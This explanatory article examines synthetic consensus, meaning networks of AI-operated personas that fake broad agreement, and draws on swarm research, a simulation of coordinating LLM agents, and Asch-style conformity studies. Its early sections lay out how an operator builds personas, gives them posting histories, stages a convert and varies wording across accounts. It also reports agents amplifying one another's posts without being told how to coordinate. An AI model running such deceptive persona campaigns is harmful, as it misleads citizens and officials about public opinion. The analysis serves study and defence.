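# Synthetic Consensus from Networks of AI-Operated Accounts

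## What synthetic consensus is and how AI-operated accounts produce it

Synthetic consensus is the false appearance that many independent people agree, when a single operator controls the accounts. Companies, parties and governments have long created it without AI by paying people to post as personas, which are invented identities with a name, a history and a manner of writing. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, make this cheaper because one program can write as many distinct personas, keep track of what each has already claimed, and answer whoever replies.

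Suppose a town council is considering selling the site of its public swimming pool, and a consultant hired by the developer secretly runs a group of accounts on the residents' forum. One of them, Anne, has posted for eight months about allotments and bin collections, and now asks whether anyone has looked at what the pool costs to heat. A second, posing as a retired heating engineer, replies with figures. A third, posing as a father of two young swimmers, objects furiously to the sale. Priya, a real resident, agrees with him, writing that children need somewhere to learn. Over the evening the engineer answers the father patiently, and a fourth account mentions that the next town's pool has free slots on Saturdays. The father gives way a little grudgingly, saying that he had not known about the repair bill and could accept a sale if the money went to buses. The consultant uses other accounts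 to give his post thirty-one likes, and a fifth account thanks everyone for a civil discussion. By morning five residents appear to favour the sale, including one who began by opposing it, and Priya is the only person in the thread still against it.

Every factual claim in that thread could be true, including the repair bill and the Saturday slots. But the consultant has falsified the number of people making those claims, which creates the false impression that “everyone is saying this”, in the words of the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*.

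The consultant's work is also astroturfing, which means passing off an organised campaign as spontaneous support from ordinary people. Astroturfing can use real people, such as paid demonstrators, and it is already a commercial service. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, cites a start-up that offers to “orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts”. When the supporters do not exist, such a service is selling synthetic consensus.

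Synthetic consensus has value because people use the apparent opinions and behaviour of others as a guide to what is true or proper, which psychologists call social proof. In 1955 the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence behind this habit. Informational influence is accepting other people's views as evidence about reality, while normative influence is conforming to their expectations to win approval or avoid ridicule. Priya might reason that five neighbours have looked into the costs and reached the same conclusion, so perhaps she has missed something. Or she might dislike being the only one who disagrees. Deutsch and Gerard expected normative influence to weaken when nobody can identify a person's judgement. If they were right, it should affect Priya, who posts under a name her neighbours know, more than the many people who read the thread without posting.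 Informational influence matters more for these silent readers, and it is also the kind that normally produces a real change of belief, according to an open textbook chapter, BCcampus' *Influencing and Conforming*.

Agreement is often good evidence when people reach their views separately. If five people had each looked into the pool's finances, Priya would learn more from their agreement than from any one of them. But the five residents all repeat one consultant's brief, so their agreement gives her no more evidence than one of them would. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* that each member of a human group is a distinct source of knowledge, whereas anyone can set up several AI agents on the same data, so the number of agents that hold an opinion has no bearing on whether it is correct.

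### How an operator builds the appearance of agreement

Producing synthetic consensus begins with creating personas. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study of the risks in Mali and Ethiopia, describes a persona as a set of cues that signal membership of a community, including a name, a photograph, regional references, religious symbols, conversational habits and political memories. The aim is to sound like “someone like me” to a particular audience, which fluent grammar alone does not guarantee. Because data is scarce, language models perform much worse in many African languages than in English, and the resulting factual and cultural errors can give a persona away. The same scarcity weakens automated moderation in those languages.

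A persona then needs a posting history. Anne's eight months of posts about bin collections serve only to make her seem like a neighbour by the time the pool comes up. Human operators have always been able to build such histories, but the work is tedious and grows with each account. Software that stores a memory for each persona removes much of the tedium.

The accounts shape the thread by playing different roles. Anne is the proposer, who raises the subject without seeming to push it. The engineer and the fourth account are supporters. The father is an apparent convert, and his change of mind shows onlookers that a reasonable opponent can be persuaded. Because he began by arguing with the others, he also makes them seem independent. The accounts do not need to agree at the outset, and a thread in which everyone agreed at once would look odd.

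Evidence from a simulation suggests that AI agents can arrange some of such a division among themselves. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built a social network of fifty AI agents and gave ten of them the task of promoting a political candidate and a hashtag. In one setting the ten knew only the goal. In a second they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met every five rounds to propose and adopt tactics. Nobody told them how to coordinate. When the agents knew only the goal, 82% of their re-shares were of one another's posts. This rose to 96% when they knew their teammates, and was no higher when they held meetings (94%). In the meetings, agents proposed that the team “rotate focus so each member highlights a different aspect of the narrative”, and that a frequent poster work with a more engaging writer.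 Each setting was run only three times, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The simulation supports mutual amplification and the sharing-out of themes, but the strategies the researchers list include nothing like the father's staged change of heart, so that subtler kind of performance remains untested.

The accounts must also vary their wording, since five identical posts would expose the operation to any attentive reader. The same simulation gives some reason to doubt that models do this unprompted. Orlando and colleagues scored how similar the agents' posts were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. The campaign agents scored between 0.89 and 0.91, the ordinary agents about 0.62, and the campaign's posts grew slightly more alike as its coordination improved. A shared candidate and hashtag would raise the score in any case, and nobody had asked these agents to avoid detection.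 Still, an operator who wants five accounts to sound like different neighbours probably has to ask for that and check the results.

Likes take the least effort to produce because they need no text and no character. They make one concession by the father look like something thirty-one people endorse.

Last, the operator adjusts the posts according to how readers react. If Priya's point about swimming lessons draws sympathy, the next posts deal with lessons. In a large campaign, the operator can do this systematically by trying two versions of a message on comparable audiences, keeping the one that does better, and repeating. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a 2025 preprint from a related group (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues), predicts millions of such trials at machine speed, though it expects human operators to keep steering in the near term and acknowledges that no system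 can improve without measurable feedback. Feedback is scarce in places like the pool forum, where a few dozen readers do not produce enough reactions to show whether one message is better than another or only did better by chance.

### Swarms and botnets

The published version of that preprint appeared in the journal *Science* in January 2026 and gave the field its working definition. For Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a malicious AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

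1. The agents keep persistent identities and memory.
2. They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to human responses.
4. They operate with minimal human oversight.
5. They can deploy across several platforms.

A scripted botnet, by contrast, is a collection of automated accounts that follow rigid scripts and post copied text on a manually set schedule. The accounts typically post in sync, flood hashtags and re-share one another, mainly to inflate the activity that ranking algorithms reward. A botnet can make a slogan trend, but it cannot respond to what a particular person says. It is also comparatively easy to catch, because detectors look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, and its accounts post the same text on a fixed timetable. AI-operated personas with different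 vocabularies and irregular hours would show less of that similarity.

Most of what people loosely call a swarm falls between these two. In their October 2026 paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues turn the definition into five dimensions that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree: multiplicity, coordination, persistence, adaptation, and collective agency, which is the capacity to divide up tasks and revise tactics with little direction. They say that a flood of AI-written political text is not in itself a swarm, and neither is a set of accounts that reposts central messages on a schedule or a team of people who use AI to run many accounts. They also describe four levels, from lowest to highest. At the first, people use AI to draft, translate or vary messages. The second consists of coordinated synthetic personas, each with its own identity but substantially under human direction.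 The third consists of adaptive campaigns, in which agents change messages and targets with reduced supervision. The fourth, which the paper treats as speculative, consists of swarms that revise their own intermediate goals.

The pool thread needs only the second level, where a consultant picks the target and the position to argue, and models write the posts. Priya would see the same screen whether a person or a program had assigned the roles, so the effect of faked agreement on her opinion does not depend on the swarm being autonomous. Autonomy does affect how many such threads one operator can run, for how long and at what cost.

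Hybrid operations, which Schroeder and colleagues also call "cyborg" propaganda, are a borderline case of synthetic consensus. Real influencers, activists or ordinary citizens receive AI-written variants of a central message, pick or edit one, and post it under their own names. Schroeder and colleagues expect these operations to come before autonomous swarms. The participants may believe what they post, but their agreement is less independent than it looks, and checking that each account belongs to a human would not reveal the coordination.

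### What is documented and what is conditional

The *Science* article openly mixes findings with forecasts. As evidence about the present, it cites the 2016 Twitter operation of Russia's Internet Research Agency, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this as a sign of the limits of slow, manual work, though they do not attribute it to technical shortcomings alone, because the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust. They also cite laboratory studies in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs, and research in which AI tools let propagandists publish more without losing credibility. Their other examples are deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of little-visited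 sites, apparently so that AI developers' web crawlers will collect them.

None of this evidence isolates the added effect of apparent agreement. The laboratory result concerns how persuasive models are, and the propaganda result concerns output. The Russian case, if it is relevant at all, is evidence against large effects.

The harms themselves the authors call “conditional claims”, more likely where platforms reward engagement and coordinated messaging and where it is hard to tell who is behind a post. Synthetic consensus comes first among them. The others include:

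- the loss of the independence between judgements on which the “wisdom of crowds” rests;
- separate false realities, tailored to separate communities;
- the contamination of the data on which later AI models train;
- mass harassment that looks spontaneous;
- a retreat of users into private groups or silence;
- a drift of attention towards celebrities and verified accounts;
- the mobilisation or suppression of voters;
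- a slow loss of trust in courts and electoral commissions, which could make “emergency” rule acceptable.

The contamination of training data is the only item on the list that the article claims somebody is already attempting. The article also includes proposed defences, from detecting improbable coordination to privacy-preserving proof of personhood.

Schroeder and colleagues softened their wording between the early text of their preprint and the article in *Science*. In the early text, they wrote that swarms create an illusion of majority agreement "within days" and that citizens update their opinions based on perceived peer norms, "not evidence". In *Science*, they dropped "within days" and wrote that citizens follow peer norms "more than evidence". This is still a strong empirical claim about how people weigh agreement against argument, and the article includes no measurement of it.

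In their essay for a general audience, Marcus and colleagues describe swarms as “now emerging” and cite an AI-enhanced Russian bot farm with 968 accounts that the United States disrupted in 2024. But the October 2026 paper, which shares two of the essay's three authors, finds “no clear evidence” that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. The paper is the better guide to whether swarms exist yet, because a bot farm whose staff use AI to write profiles and posts belongs on the lower half of the ladder.

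### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Say the consultant's thread “works”. That could mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Priya might come to favour the sale. This is a change in private opinion, which is what most people mean by persuasion. A researcher would look for it by asking her opinion in confidence, before and after.

She might instead keep opposing the sale but conclude that most of the town supports it. In that case her perceived consensus, which is her estimate of how many others hold an opinion, has changed. This estimate is probably easier to shift than her own opinion, because the thread is direct, though fraudulent, evidence of what her neighbours think and only indirect evidence of whether the sale is wise.

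Priya might stop posting even if her opinion hasn't changed, because arguing alone against five people is tiring and a little embarrassing. Schroeder and colleagues describe a harsher form, in which coordinated abuse drives journalists, academics or politicians out of public life before anyone has established that the abuse is synthetic. The effect in the pool thread would be milder, but it would reinforce itself, because once Priya goes quiet, the next reader finds no opposition at all.

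The fourth outcome does not require any citizen to change. A councillor skims the forum, counts five residents for the sale and one against, and votes accordingly. Schroeder and colleagues warn that journalists, election monitors and policymakers who use social media to gauge public opinion may mistake synthetic consensus for national opinion. The error could be largest where few people are online. The researchers cite an estimate that 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, against 74% worldwide, and those who are connected overlap heavily with those who set the national agenda. Low connectivity keeps most citizens from direct contact with the personas, but the officials who read the forums on their behalf are still exposed.

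### The multiple-source effect

The thread by the five personas may well shift Priya's opinion more than no thread would, but a single well-informed account might have shifted it as far with the same facts about heating and repairs. The multiple-source effect is the extra persuasion gained when several sources present arguments that one source could have presented alone. Measuring it requires comparing the effect of the same arguments when they come from one source and when they come from several.

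In *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech*, Lee and Nass (2004) had forty participants listen to five positive reviews of a book, either in five different computer-generated voices or all in one. Those who heard five voices rated the book more highly and expected the public to like it more, so private opinion and perceived consensus both rose even though the reviews were the same. Song and colleagues use a modern version of this design, in which one, three or five AI agents deliver the same discussion content, and measure felt social pressure separately from opinion change.

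Much of the talk about swarms compares a crowd of personas with a single post, and that changes several things at once. The pool thread could take any of these forms:

| What readers see | Voices | Arguments | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account makes one argument once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One account makes the same argument five times | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| One account makes five arguments | 1 | 5 | 5 |
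| Five accounts make the same argument | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Five accounts make one argument each | 5 | 5 | 5 |

To isolate the multiple-source effect, researchers can compare five accounts that each make a different argument with one account that makes all five. They can also compare five accounts that repeat a single argument with one account that repeats it five times. Comparing either five-account version with a single post mixes the effect of more accounts with the effect of repetition, and perhaps with that of added arguments.

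Repetition alone can make a claim feel truer, and the number of different arguments also matters. An article from the Rotman School of Management describes earlier experiments in which people with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whatever their quality. People who cared about the issue and read closely were persuaded further by nine strong arguments but put off by nine weak ones. A consultant who needs five personas to make five different arguments may not have five strong ones.

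Reach, the number of people who see any of this activity, is also separate, and the table leaves it out. More accounts can increase reach without making the thread more convincing to any one reader. In practice, likes can affect both. The thirty-one likes on the father's post make it look to Priya as if her neighbours approve, and they may also raise the post in the forum's ranking, so that more residents see it. If support for the sale then rose across the town, counting the residents who changed their minds would not show how many were swayed by the apparent agreement and how many had simply learned of the repair bill for the first time.

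## Why agreement persuades, and what theory predicts about numbers

Probability theory can show how far independent agreement ought to change a reader's mind. Omar, who reads the pool thread without posting, starts out giving even odds that the sale is the better choice for the town. Suppose a neighbour who looks into the matter favours the sale 60% of the time if it is the better choice, and 40% of the time if it is not. Dividing 60 by 40 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which measures how strongly one neighbour's support counts in favour of the sale. Under Bayes' rule, Omar should multiply his odds by 1.5 for each neighbour who reached that view independently. One supporter takes him to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Five take him to about 7.6 to 1, or 88%.

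If all five supporters repeat a single source, four of them add no evidence and Omar should stop at 60%. By making one source look like five, the consultant raises Omar's estimate by 28 percentage points.

Even 60% is too high, because the consultant's support tells Omar nothing about whether the sale is a good idea. Support has a likelihood ratio above 1 only if the source would have been less likely to give it had the sale been a bad idea. The developer is paying the consultant, who would support the sale either way, so his support has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Omar should give weight to what he can check, such as the repair bill, and none to support for selling in the thread.

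People often fail to discount agreement that comes from a shared source. In four experiments, *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) found that participants were as confident in a conclusion that came from one primary source as in one supported by several independent sources. An operator of personas also hides the shared source, so even a careful reader cannot see that there is one.

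### How many independent sources a group is worth

Real neighbours are rarely independent either. They read the same local paper and talk to each other, so their mistakes overlap. The effective number of sources in such a group is the number of fully independent sources that would provide the same amount of evidence.

Suppose that n people each estimate the pool's repair bill, that their errors are typically the same size, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). Averaging the estimates cancels the unrelated part of the errors and leaves the shared part. The variance of the average, a measure of its likely error, works out at (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times the variance of one estimate. With m independent people it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal gives

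effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five people whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore worth 5 / 3, or about 1.67 independent sources. Twenty are worth 1.9, and no group, however large, can be worth more than 1/ρ, which is 2. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reached the same kind of result for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution, and described the upper limits as “remarkably low”. In that setting, if all five people give the same estimate, Omar can replace the headcount in his sum with the effective number. He raises 1.5 to the power 1.67 instead of 5 and gets odds of about 2 to 1, or 66%.

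The formula assumes that all the sources are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the reader gives each the same weight. A persona network violates the assumption about pairs. The consultant's five accounts agree perfectly because he writes for all of them, while Priya's errors are independent of his. Putting the average correlation of these six voices into the formula gives about 1.4 sources, which is correct for a reader who counts every voice equally. A reader who knew to merge the five accounts would have two sources, one on each side, and if they were equally reliable, he would be back at even odds.

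Researchers have measured ρ for AI systems, but in a different setting, where several language models judge the same items and vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a thousand questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong when unanimous. A second calculation that does not assume equal correlations gave nearly the same figure for the number of independent judges.

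Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of three leading models from three companies correlated at 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from one model family and 0.34 between families, and 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. By contrast, Kohli roughly estimates that ten human annotators on his questions are equivalent to between four and six.

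So five AI agents that honestly studied the pool's accounts, with nobody telling them what to argue, might amount to about two independent opinions. This estimate is only a rough guide, because grading sentences is very different from arguing about a swimming pool. Hossain and colleagues also caution that the effective number does not predict how often a majority will be right, because that also depends on whether all the judges share a blind spot or only some do.

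### Social impact theory

These calculations concern what a careful reader should conclude. Social impact theory, which the psychologist Bibb Latané set out in 1981, is an attempt to describe how people actually respond, whether they treat others as evidence or want their approval. It holds that influence depends on the strength of the sources (their status or ability), their immediacy (how close they are in space or time) and their number, and that these factors multiply one another. For number alone the theory proposes

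I = sN^t

where I is the total impact, N the number of people, s the impact of one person in that situation, and t an exponent below 1. Because t is below 1, each further person adds less than the one before. If t is 0.5, nine voices have three times the effect of one, so each of the nine contributes a third of what a lone voice would.

*The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* (Latané and Wolf, 1981) describes a field experiment similar to the consultant's purchase of likes. Latané and a colleague asked 1,008 people on a university campus to sign a questionnaire about local newspapers under "Yes" or "No". Some pages already carried between one and twelve signatures, all in the same column. A single signature won over about 20% of the people who would otherwise have chosen the other column, and the best-fitting curve for the percentage won over by N signatures was 24N^0.38. On that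 curve, twelve names have about 2.6 times the effect of one, so each adds on average roughly a fifth of what a single name does alone. The curve cannot continue indefinitely, since it would reach 100% at about 43 names.

Strangers' names had this effect with no argument attached and nobody present to disapprove. But people answered by signing their own names below the others, so the experiment measured public agreement, and their private opinion of the newspapers may not have changed. Latane and Wolf acknowledge that the theory does not specify when a publicly expressed opinion becomes a private one.

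They also report a study in which participants read one-word descriptions of a stranger from up to 24 of the stranger's acquaintances, then rated how much they would like that person. These ratings are closer to private opinion. Impact grew almost exactly as the square root of the number of descriptions. But each extra acquaintance also added an adjective, so the study cannot separate the effect of more sources from that of more information.

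When the descriptions conflicted, participants seemed to subtract the smaller influence from the larger. In the pool thread, with t at 0.5 and all voices equally strong, the five accounts would have an impact of 2.24 against Priya's 1, a net push of 1.24 towards the sale. The theory also predicts that a small opposition gains a lot from each ally. If one more real resident joined Priya, the net push would fall to 0.82, and the consultant would need two more accounts to restore it.

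The theory predicts that the first person will have the most influence, but in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments one or two people had very little and a third made a large difference. Latane and Wolf suggest that Asch's students trusted their own eyes enough to need considerable pressure before they reached a "yielding threshold". That may be right, but it adds a threshold that the theory's equation does not contain.

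### Thresholds and complex contagion

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person does it too. His main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will riot if a single other person does, one needs two others, and so on up to a person who needs 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of two replaces the person with a threshold of one, the crowd is almost identical, but the riot ends with one rioter and one broken window.

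Granovetter's example extends easily to fake participants, though he was not writing about them. If an agitator plants one pretend rioter in the second crowd, the plant and the window-breaker are enough to draw in the people who need to see two rioters, and the riot again spreads to all 100 people, 99 of whom would not have joined without the plant. But if everyone else in the square needed to see at least ten rioters, eight plants would draw in no one, and a ninth could set off the whole crowd.

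Granovetter lists rumours among the other applications of his model, since some people need to hear a rumour from more than one person before they believe it enough to pass it on. Sociologists use the term complex contagion for spread that requires contact with several adopters, unlike a cold, which one carrier can transmit. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, classify Granovetter's thresholds as a form of complex contagion. The best-known laboratory case is an experiment in which a committed minority of about 25% overturned a group's convention. Several personas can supply the repeated contacts that complex contagion requires if people take them for separate individuals.

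Who the voices appear to be may also matter. In one version of the model, Granovetter counts each friend as two strangers. A person who will join a riot once half the crowd has joined stays out when 48 of 100 people are rioting. But if she has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them are among the 48, she responds as if 63 of 120 people were rioting, or 52.5%, and joins. By the same reasoning, accounts that pass for familiar neighbours could reach a person's threshold in smaller numbers than accounts that are obviously strangers.

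These models suit some of the consultant's aims better than others. They concern a choice between two actions whose downsides depend on how many other people act. Riots fit because a large crowd makes arrest less likely. Signing a petition for the sale, or speaking for it at a public meeting, is somewhat similar. Omar's private judgement of whether the sale is wise does not fit, because an opinion nobody can see becomes no safer to hold when others share it. If private belief does have a threshold, the reason must be different, perhaps that one or two supporters are easy to dismiss as cranks.

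### The spiral of silence

Thresholds can also apply to speaking. In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people fear isolation and constantly monitor which opinions are gaining or losing ground. Those who think their side is winning speak freely, while those who think it is losing say less. Their silence makes the apparent winner look stronger, which discourages more of its opponents from speaking.

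To test this, she asked West Germans to imagine a long train journey on which the other passengers began discussing a controversial subject. In August 1972 she compared two groups who both expected socialism to establish itself in the country. Of the 229 people who welcomed the prospect, 53% said they would want to discuss it, compared with 28% of the 388 who regarded it as a danger. The smaller group would therefore have supplied about 121 willing speakers and the larger about 109, so a passenger listening to them all would have misjudged which view was more common. The difference persisted both among people interested in politics and among those who were not.

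An imagined conversation is weak evidence of what people do in a real one. The survey also did not test whether changing people's impression of public opinion would silence them, and supporters of socialism may have been more talkative for other reasons. On two of her topics, minorities of 17 to 25% were at least as willing to speak as the majority, which contradicts the simple version of the theory. She concluded that a long struggle can leave a “hard core” of people who no longer care about isolation. Priya may belong to such a core, in which case the consultant could not silence her by adding more accounts.

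If the theory is right, personas can silence real opponents of the sale without persuading them, and a survey of private opinion would show no change. But Noelle-Neumann expected people's own views to follow the apparent trend after a delay. She reported that voting intentions in the 1972 election moved towards the side that showed its support more forcefully.

### Four predictions about numbers

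Together, these theories allow four relationships between the number of personas and their effect. The relationships differ in both the total opinion change and the average change per persona.

| Shape | Total effect as personas are added | Per-persona effect | Reason to expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional growth | Rises by the same amount each time | Constant | Readers treat every voice as independent evidence |
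| Diminishing returns | Keeps rising, by less each time | Falls steadily | Social impact theory, or readers who assume that sources overlap |
| Threshold | Stays near zero, then jumps | Near zero, highest at the critical number, then falling | Threshold models and complex contagion |
| Reversal | Rises, peaks and declines | Falls, and turns negative if the total does | Reactance or suspicion |

Reactance is resistance to felt pressure, and it sometimes moves people in the opposite direction. Omar might accept a point from two neighbours but resist it when nine press it on him. An older argument that more people can persuade less comes from the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Charlan Nemeth. As Latane and Wolf recount, they held that a lone dissenter can be more influential than a small group because she is more consistent, attracts more attention and shows more courage. Nemeth's own experiment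 gives this little support. When her confederates called blue slides "blue-green" in front of six ordinary participants, three confederates had more influence than one or two, and adding a fourth made no significant difference.

Suspicion could make additional supporters reduce a reader's confidence, even if the reader feels no pressure. Suppose Omar thinks there is a 1% chance that the thread is staged, and that a staged thread would show unanimous support whether or not the sale was wise. If genuine neighbours are as informative as before, one supporter raises his confidence in the sale to 60% and five raise it to 81%. With ten, it falls to 61%, because ten people rarely all agree by chance and staging has become the more likely explanation. Beyond ten, it falls back towards the 50% he started with. These figures depend on the 1%, but any suspicion above zero eventually has the same result.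 The consultant therefore also has a reason to stage the father's objections.

To tell the four shapes apart, an experimenter would have to measure the multiple-source effect at more than two group sizes, with arguments and posts held constant. If five voices had 2.2 times the effect of one, the result would fit the square-root curve, but also a jump at the third voice or a peak at three followed by a decline. Groups of one, two, four, eight and sixteen would be far more informative. Under proportional growth, each doubling of the voices would double the effect, and under social impact theory with t at 0.5, each doubling would multiply it by about 1.4. If there were a threshold, several doublings would have almost no effect before one had a large effect. If there were a reversal, one of the doublings would reduce the total effect.

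Measured in percentage points, the effect of each additional independent supporter depends on where a person starts. Omar goes from 50% to 60, 69, 77, 84 and 88%, so each supporter adds less than the last. A sceptic who began at 10% would go to 14, 20, 27, 36 and 46%, with each supporter adding more. In both cases, each supporter multiplies the odds by 1.5. Researchers can avoid being misled by these different patterns if they record where people start and analyse the logarithm of the odds, which rises by the same amount with each independent supporter.

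Averages can also hide thresholds. If ten readers each change their minds abruptly, one after the first voice, another after the second and so on up to the tenth, their average rises in a straight line, which looks like proportional growth. To find such thresholds, researchers have to follow the same reader as the voices accumulate. A tipping point for a whole forum can only be found by repeating the experiment in many forums, because the outcome in any one of them can depend on a few individuals. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a population whose thresholds for joining a riot are spread evenly from 0 to 99%. He calculated that about half of these crowds would produce one rioter or none, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the population exactly.

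If the effect does reverse, the experimenter could test why by convincing some readers that every account belongs to a different real person. The reversal should disappear among these readers if suspicion caused it, but remain if reactance did, because ten real neighbours can put as much pressure on a reader as ten invented ones.

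## Experiments on how many human voices it takes

The standard experiment on group size dates from the early 1950s, when the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether students would agree with a group that was plainly wrong. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes how seven to nine young men sat in a classroom and took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people who judged alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. But all the men except one were working for Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The exception spoke near the end, after hearing most of the others. Asch put 123 students in this position, and they gave the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time.

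In another series, Asch varied the number of opponents from one to fifteen. This table gives his error rates and two columns calculated from them.

| Opponents | Wrong answers | Percentage points per opponent | Change for each opponent added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.6 | n/a |
| 2 | 13.6% | 6.8 | +10.0 |
| 3 | 31.8% | 10.6 | +18.2 |
| 4 | 35.1% | 8.8 | +3.3 |
| 6 | 35.2% | 5.9 | +0.05 |
| 7 | 37.1% | 5.3 | +1.9 |
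| 9 | 35.1% | 3.9 | −1.0 |
| 15 | 31.2% | 2.1 | −0.65 |

In Asch's experiments, three opponents had almost nine times the effect of one, whereas simple diminishing returns would predict less than three times. Starting from his figure for one opponent, the square-root version of social impact theory would predict 6.2% wrong answers against three, and even strict proportionality would predict only 10.8%. The effect per opponent rises up to three opponents and then falls, and with fifteen it is about a fifth of what it is with three. Subtracting the errors people make when alone, which are below 1%, hardly changes this pattern.

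Part of the acceleration comes from measuring errors in percentage points. The second opponent multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 4.2, the third by 3.0 and the fourth by 1.2. The first multiplied them by at least 3.7, and by more if the error rate of people alone was well under 1%. On that scale, the first opponent may have mattered as much as the second or third. This is a rough check, because the percentages pool students who always yielded with students who never did. But on either scale, the growth stops abruptly after three or four opponents, which diminishing returns do not predict. Under the square-root rule, fifteen opponents should have had 2.2 times the effect of three, but they had no greater effect.

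Asch thought that three people were enough to look representative. *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) explains his reasoning: a student can dismiss one or two people as odd, but once the group seems to speak for people in general, further members only confirm that conclusion. Bond also describes a different explanation, by the psychologists Campbell and Fairey, for why a single opponent has so little effect. In their view, disagreeing with one person is an everyday event and carries no stigma, so social pressure begins only when several people are on the other side.

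The exact figures should be treated with caution because Bond found that Asch's own reports are inconsistent about the sizes of his groups. The largest majority is 16 in one version and 10 to 15 in a reprint a year later, and a majority of eight, which had the most participants in the first report, is missing from the 1955 results. The samples were also small. The first report covers 144 students, of whom 50 faced the majority of eight, leaving an average of about 19 for each of the other five sizes. Differences of two or three points between the larger groups could easily be due to chance, but the difference between one opponent and three is much less likely to be.

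### An ally, and an ally who changes sides

Breaking the group's unanimity had a greater effect than changing its size. When Asch gave the student a partner who answered correctly, the student made only a quarter as many errors. Errors still fell to 9% when the dissenter always chose a line that was further from the truth than the majority's. One visible opponent such as Priya may therefore do a good deal to protect other residents who doubt the case for the sale, even if they do not find her argument convincing.

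Asch also tested something close to the consultant's staged conversion. A partner answered correctly for six rounds, and with his support 18 of 27 students never gave in to the majority. When he then joined the majority, the students' errors rose abruptly to about the level seen in students who had faced a unanimous group from the start. In a variant, the partner instead left the room for an appointment with the dean, and errors rose less.

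Like the deserting partner in Asch's experiment, the father in the pool thread starts on Priya's side and then joins the other. Asch's result suggests that his change of mind would weaken her resistance more than his falling silent would. But it doesn't suggest that a convert is more persuasive than someone who agreed with the majority all along, because desertion only brought errors back to the level that a unanimous majority produces. While the father is still objecting, he may even strengthen Priya's resistance.

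These experiments measured public compliance, and only partly belief. When Asch interviewed the students who had yielded most, some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right, while others said they had not wanted to spoil his results. Nobody gave any arguments, so the content was constant in that sense. But each extra opponent also repeated the wrong answer, and Asch never had one man announce it three times. His figures therefore cannot separate the effect of the number of people from the effect of hearing the answer again.

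### How far Asch's result generalises

In *Culture and Conformity*, Bond and Smith (1996) combined 133 experiments that used Asch's line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. Participants gave the majority's wrong answer 29% of the time on average, and the rate ranged from 0% to 60% across experiments. In the strictest replications it was 25%, compared with Asch's 37%. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was generally higher in cultures that put the group before the individual. In the American experiments, conformity was lower when the majority belonged to a different social group from the participant, which supports the consultant's decision to create neighbours rather than outsiders.

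The same analysis is much less decisive about the effect of the majority's size. Larger majorities produced more conformity in the American experiments, but an S-shaped curve, the power curve of social impact theory and a straight line all fitted the results about equally well. Just over a third of the experiments used a majority of three, the number Asch thought sufficient, and hardly any used more than eight, so they provide little evidence about larger crowds.

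More recent work suggests that the effect persists and extends beyond judgments of line length. FORRT's *Conformity*, a chapter in an open textbook, describes a study by Franzen and Mader (2023) as a close replication of Asch. With five confederates in each group, Franzen and Mader found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when participants earned money for correct answers. When the confederates gave unanimous answers to political statements, participants went along 38% of the time. Those answers were also public, and because every group had five confederates, the study cannot show how much each additional voice adds.

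Unlike Asch's students, people who read a forum in silence give no answer that others can hear. Bond separated the line experiments by whether the majority would learn participants' answers, and by whether groups met face to face or sat in separate booths, where a panel showed them what they took to be the others' answers. He measured conformity by how many more errors participants made under pressure, and the average increase across all 125 experiments was about 0.9 standard deviations.

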